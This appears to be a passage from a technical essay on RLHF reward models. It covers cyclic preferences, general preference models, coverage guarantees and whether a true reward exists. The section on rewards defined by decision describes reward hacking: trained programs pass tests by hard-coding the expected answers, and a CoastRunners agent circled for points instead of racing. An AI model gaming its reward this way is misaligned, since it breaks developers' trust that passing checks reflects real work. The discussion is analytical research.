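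| Pair | Log-odds | Difference in reward | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.847 | 0.565 | 0.282 |
| B over C | 0.847 | 0.565 | 0.282 |
| A over C | 0.847 | 1.130 | −0.282 |

This judge has a consistent ranking, but the cyclic part is not zero because the preferences don't fit a Bradley–Terry scale. A model can therefore gain accuracy from its cyclic part even if nobody's preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

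Training a hybrid may not produce this split. The remainder averages to zero only if the vectors do, and in one trained model the average vector was (0.13, −0.51). Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may account for some of the ranking.

### Tests on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four small datasets in which every set of preferences formed a cycle. The vector model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single score can correctly order at most two of the three pairs in a cycle, or 66.7%. The vector model was trained for 50 passes through a few hundred examples and tested on the same dataset, though Zhang and colleagues say the test pairs were different.

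The cycles did not come from anyone's choices. Zhang and colleagues built them from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model rated responses for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. They looked for sets of responses in which A had a higher rating than B on one criterion, B than C on another, and C than A on a third or on one already used. It is easy to find such sets. Suppose the ratings are:

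| Response | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Response A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness, so the three count as a cycle. But a judge who adds up the ratings would rank them A, B, C, and a judge who uses any single criterion would have no cycle either. The cycle appears only because the criterion changes from pair to pair and isn't an input to the model. Adding that input would remove the cycle, and a separate reward for each criterion could then fit the data.

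Huang, Li and colleagues extended these datasets with a fourth response rated higher than the other three on every criterion used. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to rank the fourth response above the others, which gets three of the six pairs right and leaves the rest to chance. It then rose toward 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid got through the first stage faster than a vector model with four numbers per response and ended with higher accuracy. The vector model with two numbers per response never learned the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

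### Gains on ordinary benchmarks

The standard benchmarks can't show whether a model represents cyclic preferences. Each RewardBench question pairs a better response with a worse one, so a scalar reward could answer every question correctly. RewardBench 2 mostly asks for the best of four responses, which a scalar reward could also identify. If a general preference model does better on these benchmarks, the reason must be something other than cycles in the test questions.

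On RewardBench 2, Huang, Li and colleagues report these average scores for models built on a 2-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter language model:

| Model | 2 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| Vector model, better of two versions | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid, better of two versions | 57.63 | 70.95 |

The hybrid beats the best alternative by 1.23 points for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger one. Minor design changes had effects of similar size. Making the cyclic part's scale independent of the prompt lowered the smaller hybrid's score by 1.14 points. Letting the vectors vary in length raised one version of the larger hybrid to 71.25, above the best score in the table. Each figure is a single score without an error bar, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

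Huang, Li and colleagues emphasize the Ties part of the benchmark, in which several answers are equally correct. With the smaller model, the hybrid scored 39.22% on Ties and Bradley–Terry scored 37.25%. These percentages match a test with 102 items, so the difference is two items, or one item with the larger model.

A repeat of the earlier experiment also shrank the advantage of the vector model. Both teams trained 2-billion-parameter models on versions of the same dataset of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on the original RewardBench:

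| Model | Zhang and colleagues | Huang, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 |
| Vector model, two numbers | 80.33 | 80.99 |
| Vector model, four numbers | 80.43 | 80.79 |

The vector model scored about the same in both experiments, but the Bradley–Terry model scored almost 5 points higher in the second. The vector model's best lead in the table fell from 5.6 points to 1.2. Most of the original gain therefore seems to come from a weak Bradley–Terry baseline.

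Zhang and colleagues also used the preference models to train policies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the policies' answers with those of a reference model. Policies trained with the vector model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons, but lower win rates in 10 of the 12 after a correction for answer length. In one pair of final policies, the one trained with the vector model gave answers that were 20% longer on average.

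The hybrid did better on this measure. With 2-billion-parameter preference models, the length-corrected win rate after three rounds was 43.0% for the hybrid, 40.3% for the vector model and 40.1% for Bradley–Terry. It rose to 44.75% when Huang, Li and colleagues changed the weights of the hybrid's two parts from round to round:

| Round | Weight of the reward | Weight of the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
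| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The most successful version thus ignored the cyclic part in the first round and kept it below half its full weight after that. With the 8-billion-parameter hybrid, this schedule reached 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for constant weights and 38.7% for the reverse schedule, which starts with the cyclic part alone. This pattern suggests that most of the hybrid's performance came from the ranking. To find out whether real cycles contributed anything, researchers would need repeated human votes on several responses to the same prompt, as in the tests for cycles described earlier.

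### The price in data

Dropping the single score also makes it harder to guarantee a good policy from a fixed set of comparisons. Such guarantees depend on concentrability, a measure of how well the data cover a policy. One version divides the policy's probability of writing each response by the probability under the model that wrote the dataset's responses, and takes the largest ratio. For a policy that always writes response A, the ratio is 2 if the dataset's model writes A half the time, and 1,000 if it writes A once in a thousand responses, in which case A will seldom appear in the comparisons.

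Under Bradley–Terry, it can be enough for the data to cover one good policy, even if they cover others poorly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for χPO (chi-squared preference optimization), a small change to DPO. The learned policy's true reward comes close to a target policy's, with an error that depends on how well the data cover the target and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

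To achieve this, the algorithm must avoid relying too heavily on scores for responses that are rare in the data, because such a response can score too high when it appears in only a few misleading comparisons, or in none. The usual KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, whereas the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. The chi-squared penalty therefore penalises the policy more strongly for favouring responses that the starting model almost never writes.

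Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee for general preferences. Their Theorem 7.1 concerns two situations that differ only in people's true preferences. In each, the data cover a minimax winner with a coefficient of at most 2, and the learner knows that one of two preference models is correct, so realizability holds. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in at least one of them. The gap measures how far a policy is from being unbeatable, and a value of 1/8 means the strongest rival beats it about 53% of the time.

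A small example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. The model that writes the dataset's responses produces A and B equally often and never C. People's preferences are one of the following:

| Preference probability | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.75 | 0 |
| B over C | 0 | 0.75 |

In situation 1, the minimax winner always writes A, which ties with B and beats C. In situation 2, it always writes B. The data cover each of these policies with a coefficient of 2. But they compare only A and B, which tie in both situations, so the developer can't tell which situation is real even from a million comparisons. If the developer chooses A and situation 2 is real, C beats the policy every time. The safest choice is to write each response a third of the time, but even then some rival wins 58% of the time, whichever situation is real.

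Bradley–Terry rules this example out. If A and B tie, they have the same reward, so they must do equally well against C. The developer can then learn from comparisons between A and B that the two responses are equally good. Under a general preference model, two responses can tie with each other even though one beats a third and the other loses to it, so the data must also include the rivals that could beat the chosen policy.

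Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that broader coverage is enough. One sufficient condition, unilateral concentrability, requires the data to cover the minimax winner paired with every other policy. A weaker one requires that, for any policy the algorithm might choose, the data cover some rival that does almost as well against that policy as its strongest rival does. The data in the example meet neither condition because C never appears.

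### What greedy sampling recovers

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee for the game in which a KL penalty applies to both players. Its algorithm, called greedy sampling, estimates the preference model from the data and solves the game as if the estimate were correct. With offline data, it needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to reduce the error to ε, whereas earlier work needed 1/ε². Halving the error therefore doubles the number of comparisons instead of quadrupling it.

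The coverage condition requires the data to cover pairs of responses drawn from the starting model. It holds almost automatically if that model wrote the responses in the data. The penalty keeps the solution close to the starting model. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model, or less than e^(−1/β) times as likely. Data that cover the starting model therefore cover every policy that could be the solution.

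The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the penalty changes the game. In the example with two situations, the starting model never writes C, so neither player may write it. A policy that solves the penalised game can still lose badly to C if C later comes from another source.

The guarantee also becomes very weak when the penalty is small. With η = 1/β, the theorem requires at least

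8η × (e^(2η) + 4η²e^(8η)) × C × log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C is the coverage coefficient, N is the number of preference models under consideration and δ is the permitted chance of failure. At β = 1, the part that depends on η is about 95,000. In the corresponding theorem for Bradley–Terry it is about 120. At β = 0.1 it is about 10^39. These are upper bounds, and the true requirements may be far lower. In simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling did almost as well as more elaborate methods.

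But at β = 1, where the theorem is most useful, the game hardly changes the policy. In the earlier example, the starting model writes A, B and C 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, and the solution is about 80%, 9% and 11%.

### Objections to giving up the reward

General preference models still assume that the data reflect true preference probabilities. Wu and colleagues assume that a fixed probability exists for every prompt and pair of responses, and that their model class contains these probabilities. The first assumption is much weaker than the claim that a true reward exists, because it holds for any fixed population that judges under fixed conditions, even if its preferences form cycles. The second can still fail. For example, a model that gives each response two numbers cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. More data then lead only to the closest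 fit the model class allows, as they do when no reward fits the preferences.

Unstable judgments remain a problem, because P(A over B), like a reward, does not take as input how the question was worded or asked. Defenders of general preference models can reply that such a model at least represents the average choice for each pair correctly, which a reward may not. But if the annotators worked under the wrong conditions, the model only reproduces their judgments more faithfully.

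A random policy can also be an odd way to answer one person's question. If preferences among three treatments for an illness form a cycle, a patient who asks once gains little from knowing that the chatbot would recommend each a third of the time. However, language models already choose their words at random, and any fixed answer would lose to some alternative two thirds of the time. The objection is strongest when the cycle comes from pooling groups with different rankings, as with the three groups in Condorcet's example. If the chatbot can find out a user's group, it can give that group's favourite answer instead of randomising.

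The minimax winner also reflects how much people care only through the preference probabilities. In the college-admissions example, the answer that mentions Pell Grants loses most comparisons. With only two possible answers, the minimax winner never mentions the grants, however much low-income students would gain from the information. Replacing the reward with pairwise preferences can remove the errors caused by forcing cyclic preferences onto a scale, but the majority still decides whether the grants are mentioned.

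Finally, a policy can beat every rival and still give bad answers. If every answer the model can write recommends a dangerous dose, the minimax winner still picks whichever of them people like best. A Bradley–Terry reward has the same weakness, since its zero point is arbitrary. Either model can be partly fixed by including a fixed alternative, such as a refusal to answer, and requiring the policy's response to beat it. The developer must then choose an alternative good enough to serve as the standard.

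## Defining the true reward as an ideal or by decision

Someone who believes in a true reward can accept that people's choices form cycles, shift with the wording of a question and change from day to day. They can define r* as what people would judge with full information and time to reflect, and treat actual choices as imperfect evidence of it. An annotator who prefers a fluent but false answer has then misjudged r*, much as a language model that ranks Denver as the third-largest American city is wrong about its size.

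But Denver has a population whether or not anyone estimates it well, whereas an ideal judgment is definite only if we can say who would make it and under what conditions.

### The ideal adviser

The best-known attempt to say this comes from philosophical theories of what is good for a person. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination and flawless reasoning about how to reach his goals. Railton calls the resulting person A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if he were to find himself in A's position.

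In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because the two may need different things. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, for instance, but Lonnie might. Similarly, an expert judging an explanation of fractions should ask what would help a beginner, even if the expert would find a shorter answer more useful.

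Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. They explain how r* could exist even if nobody's actual choices fit a scalar reward, but they provide less than RLHF needs. Railton's adviser produces a ranking, possibly with ties. Railton also doesn't assume that the same things are good for everyone, so one person's ideal reward may differ from another's.

The sizes of the gaps between rewards are also hard to define. An ideal judge with a strict preference would choose the same response every time, so the frequency of its choices wouldn't show how large the gap is. How often real annotators choose that response may only reflect how easy an error is to notice, as with the drug dose. The sizes would have to be inferred from something else, such as the ideal judge's choices between lotteries.

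### Whether the adviser's verdict is definite

The result of reflection might depend on the order in which a person learns things. Suppose someone is comparing two answers about whether to eat meat. If they visit a slaughterhouse before reading about nutrition, they may weigh the same facts differently than if they had read first. Railton suggests building A+'s judgment through a series of small changes in belief, but acknowledges that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the result. If the order does matter, there is a different ideal reward for each order, and r* is definite only where those rewards agree.

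Railton also admits that giving someone all this knowledge could change the interests the procedure is meant to reveal. He compares this to surveys, where asking about preferences can alter them, and argues that the problem is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the interests are unreal.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, goes further and calls the approach unworkable. An adviser who compares possible lives has to know what living each one would be like, and some of that knowledge may be impossible to combine. Someone who knows what it is like to lose a religious faith may no longer be able to appreciate what it is like never to have doubted it. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could take in all these lives. She argues, in Norlin's (1995) summary, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who remembers thousands of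 lives might care about very different things.

These objections matter most for advice about careers, religion or having children. Comparing two answers to a programming question doesn't require imagining a whole life, and extra time and information will usually improve the judgment. A developer can also test part of the claim on such questions by giving annotators an hour and access to sources, then checking whether their judgments become more consistent.

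Another issue is whether the ideal judge discovers which response is better or makes it better by preferring it. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's paper, quotes a passage that distinguishes these views. A correct drug dose is correct whatever anyone thinks, so an informed judge only discovers it. But if one poem is better for a reader only because an idealised version of that reader would prefer it, any vagueness in the idealisation makes r* vague too.

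Someone also has to choose which idealisation to use. Murphy (1999) notes that Railton's theory requires full information, while Richard Brandt's includes only established facts. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences themselves cannot determine what counts as "full information", so this takes a separate judgment about what matters. *On the limits of idealized values* makes a similar point about individuals, arguing that hypothetical versions of you can't settle what you value unless you choose to let them.

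### Purifying preferences

Economists have a more practical version of the same idea. When a person's choices are inconsistent, many behavioural economists treat some of those choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

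The method works well when an independent standard identifies the mistake. Some energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can reasonably assume that they wanted to pay less. A developer who removes the effect of a response's position on the screen can just as reasonably assume that raters didn't mean to favor a response for its position.

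Often there is no such standard. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is too high or too low.

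One option is to keep only the preferences that people hold under every framing. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule like this, which can also exclude choices people made when their reasoning was impaired. In the mug example, we would learn that these students generally prefer the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug, but not how they rank the mug against $5. The rule would also leave some pairs of language model responses unranked.

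Another approach is to model the errors and remove them. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then removes both effects to obtain the patient's "corrected" preferences. But the patient might really care more about losses, and the correction would then remove part of what the patient values.

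Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent reasoner trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have theories of how the shell works, but the economists who use purification don't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

To test the assumption, they imagine Joe, who chooses whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination toward the more prominent one. His choices would then depend on the display, as Joe's do, even though he has made no mistake.

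*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, they can serve as a standard for judging a person's choices without assuming a perfect reasoner inside that person. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it does not determine the price of the mug, since a person could consistently value it at either $3.12 or $7.12.

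### Different rewards that predict the same choices

Even if an ideal reward exists, choices alone can't reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

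They also give three simple pairs that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and the planner is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action.

The same problem arises with noisy comparisons. Suppose three answers to a medical question differ in tone: A is confident, B neutral and C cautious. Annotators' choices fit a Bradley–Terry scale with scores of 2, 1 and 0. These scores could be the true rewards, or they could be true rewards plus an error that depends on tone:

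| Response | Accurate judges: true reward | Accurate judges: error | Biased judges: true reward | Biased judges: error | Score that fits the choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (confident) | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| B (neutral) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (cautious) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Both explanations give the same preference probabilities, so no number of comparisons between these responses can show which is correct. The data would also pass every test for cycles and for a single scale, because an error that adds a fixed amount to each response's score cancels around every loop of comparisons.

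If the starting model writes each answer a third of the time and β = 1, RLHF trains it to write A about two thirds of the time. This raises the average true reward from 1 to 1.58 if the judges are accurate, but lowers it to 0.42 if they are biased.

The result also explains why no pattern of choices can refute an ideal reward. In the Condorcet cycle where each response beats the next with probability 2/3, ideal rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the choices if errors subtract 0.31 from the log-odds of A over B and of B over C, and add 2.69 to those of C over A. Ideal rewards of 0, 1 and 2 fit equally well with other errors. A defender can therefore keep r* whatever the annotators choose, but their choices then provide no evidence for it.

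Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't identify their true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite. The three pairs above are also close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language is a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic description of someone's values and biases would be longer, because it must specify, for example, why some purchases are more open to bias than others.

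Their setup favours the learner by assuming it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even so, whatever policy the learner follows, some reward that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the maximum.

### Assumptions that help

People routinely make sense of each other's mistakes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how others go wrong. They call these assumptions normative because they cannot be learned from observation alone. In the medical example, a developer could assume that tone has no value of its own, then ask annotators to compare versions of the same answer that differ only in tone. The annotators' choices would show how large the bias is. Without the assumption, the same experiment would show only that people like confident answers.

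Developers can also rule out some explanations of an annotator's choices by learning what the annotator believes. Suppose someone watches two videos of a self-driving car and prefers the slower, safer route. The faster route saves one unit of value, but the person might think it has a 10% chance of a crash that loses 20 units, or a 1% chance of a crash that loses 200. The expected loss is 2 units in both cases, so both explanations predict the same choice. If the developer can find out which probability the person had in mind, they can tell how bad the person considers a crash to be.

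*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect preferences. Before comparing pairs of driving videos, some participants watched the car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Each group had 46 people after quality checks. People who had seen the crash chose the safer driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants said they were extremely confident in.

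In their model, the annotator judges an action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as the annotator expects. The ideal annotator has accurate beliefs about what the trained agent will be able to do. The best judgment therefore depends on who will act on it, which complicates the usual picture of an ideal judge. For example, a narrow cliff road is the better route for a perfect driver but a worse one for a clumsy driver with the same goal.

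Under simplifying assumptions, Dandekar and colleagues prove that if the annotator's estimate of an action's value is off by δ in one situation, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ < 1 sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 lowers expected return by at most 5. In their simulations of a small grid with cliffs, accurate beliefs about the agent mostly led to better policies. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 if the simulated annotator knew this and 3.47 if the annotator expected random moves half the time. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, an annotator who expected perfect behaviour produced a better policy (3.11) than one with accurate beliefs (1.47).

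Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, show when knowing an evaluator's beliefs is enough to recover their values. They assume that a person values an outcome as a weighted sum of its features, with fixed weights, and scores what they see by the features they believe are present. In an early robotics experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we know that an evaluator believed this and gave a score of 5, we can assign the 5 to grasping the ball and 0 to the actual behaviour.

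The scores may not determine all of the evaluator's values. For example, if the evaluator never believes that the robot has damaged anything, we can't infer from the scores how bad damage would be. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features that the evaluator believes in, across everything they see, span all those that can occur. Using this result requires knowing a lot about the evaluator. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of the features people care about, and suggest approximating one with the internal representations of large AI models.

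A more general assumption is that people make good use of limited time and attention. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that this assumption could rule out explanations such as anti-rational planning. It would also give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. Xing's deliberative reward relies on the related idea that limited attention explains the gap between a person's choices and their considered judgment. The assumption is plausible, but people's choices alone can't confirm it.

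### Values without a common measure

Even a perfect judge might be unable to rank every pair of responses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may know every relevant fact and still find neither option better, nor the two equally good. If so, more information won't complete their preferences, and the failure of completeness discussed earlier affects ideal judgments as well as actual ones.

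Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways to represent such gaps. A vector-valued reward gives each response a separate number for each value. Suppose that the numbers for accuracy and kindness are:

| Response | Accuracy | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

A and B both beat C because each is at least as good on both values and better on one. Neither A nor B beats the other, even if A's accuracy rises to 3.1. One could also give each response a range of possible utilities, or record preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring kindness when the user is grieving.

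A chatbot has to answer even when its options can't be fully ranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three steps: evaluate the options on each value separately, combine the values as far as the context allows, then decide. The second step may leave some options unranked. They recommend aligning AI systems with standards for a role, such as that of a good assistant, instead of with individual preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards.

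Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick" models of value. A thick concept, such as honesty or cruelty, both describes and evaluates, whereas "preferred" means only that one option ranks above another. A preference for a long answer looks the same whether the user is curious or just thinks long answers are cleverer. A thick model would record the reason. For instance, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy more than about living as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

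Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. However, they drew their sample from papers that cite four influential works that helped establish training on human preferences, including the InstructGPT paper, so a different sample might have relied on preferences less.

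### The case for an approximate scalar

Defenders of a scalar reward can accept that values are sometimes incommensurable and still argue that one number is a useful approximation. Utility functions are useful largely because they are compact. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, a complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations.

Keeping values separate can also leave too many comparisons undecided. If two qualities are unrelated, one response will be better on both in half of all pairs. With ten unrelated qualities, one response will be better on all ten in only one pair in 512. Real qualities are often correlated, so the share would usually be higher, but a developer would still need some way to trade the qualities off against each other.

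If an ideal judge's preferences over finitely many responses contain no cycle, some scalar reward agrees with every one of those preferences, even if the judge leaves some pairs unranked. The reward will also rank those pairs, but this does little harm if either response is acceptable.

The harm depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. Suppose the ideal judge can't rank A and B, but A's reward is 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, training multiplies the likelihood of A relative to B by about 1.1. With β = 0.05, it multiplies it by about 7.4. A widely used chatbot would then settle this hard choice the same way for most of its users, although many might have settled it differently.

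### Rewards that exist by decision

A developer can choose a reward instead of asking what people would ideally judge. For example, the reward for a program might be 1 if it passes every test in a test suite and 0 otherwise. This reward exists, and the developer can compute it without training a reward model. Its average is easy to interpret because it equals the chance that a program passes, but the reward may still be a poor choice.

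Suppose 20% of a model's programs pass the tests, but only half of those solve the problem and the other half just contain the expected answers. If training maximises this reward with β = 0.25, the share that passes rises to 93%, and the share that cheats rises from 10% to 47% because both kinds of program get the same reward. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a real case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an AI agent got a high score by crashing around in circles without finishing the course. The agent maximised the reward the developers had chosen, but they had wanted it to race.

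Proof checkers are much harder to exploit, but someone still has to write the statement to prove. If a theorem is supposed to be about numbers above 5, but a typo makes it about numbers both above 5 and below 3, any conclusion follows because no such numbers exist. The checker will correctly accept the proof, but the proof has no bearing on the question mathematicians had in mind.

Written rubrics extend this approach to answers that no program can check. A rubric for questions about medication might look like this:

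| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a safe dose | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about other medicines | 3 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges the user's worry | 1 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 6 | 8 |

The points set how much safety counts relative to sympathy, even if the two have no natural common measure. Because each answer gets its own total, ranking answers by their totals can't produce a cycle. But the points can be badly chosen. Under this rubric, an answer with a dangerous dose, a warning and some sympathy gets 4 points, while a refusal gets none.

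A rubric defines a reward only once it is clear who or what applies it. People may disagree about whether an answer acknowledges a worry, and the same person may change their mind, so each criterion can bring back the problems of noise and context. If the developer has one language model apply the rubric with fixed instructions and no randomness, the scores are definite, but the reward is whatever that model outputs, including its mistakes.

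Edelman and colleagues raise a similar concern about written constitutions and specifications for AI systems, which they say leave the model to interpret the text without any theory of what values are or how they relate to each other. They warn that vague principles need constant patching and can fail in new situations, as when a moderation system bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. A detailed rubric leaves less room for interpretation, but each new type of question needs its own.

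### When a reward model plays the human

Researchers also choose the true reward when they simulate annotators. Usually a large "gold" reward model scores the responses, and the simulated annotators choose between them according to those scores, often with Bradley–Terry noise. Researchers then train another reward model on these choices, optimize a policy against it, and use the gold model to score the policy's responses.

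Nobody can measure the true reward directly when the annotators are human, so such simulations can reveal problems that would otherwise stay hidden. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained smaller reward models on the choices of a gold model with 6 billion parameters. As they optimised policies against the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. If a method fails in a simulation where a true reward exists, there is little reason to trust it in settings where one might not exist.

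In Dandekar and colleagues' grid experiments, every simulated preference comes from a reward that the researchers wrote down. Success in such a simulation can show that a method recovers a true reward when there is one, but not that people have one.

Training the gold model on human choices does not solve this problem. In Condorcet's example, a scalar gold model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three responses the same score. The simulated annotators then choose at random, and their choices pass every test for a single scale. A new reward model can match the gold model perfectly, although both are wrong about every pair. A general preference model used as the simulated human would preserve the cycle. Researchers could run the same experiment with both kinds of simulated human to see how much their method depends on a true reward.
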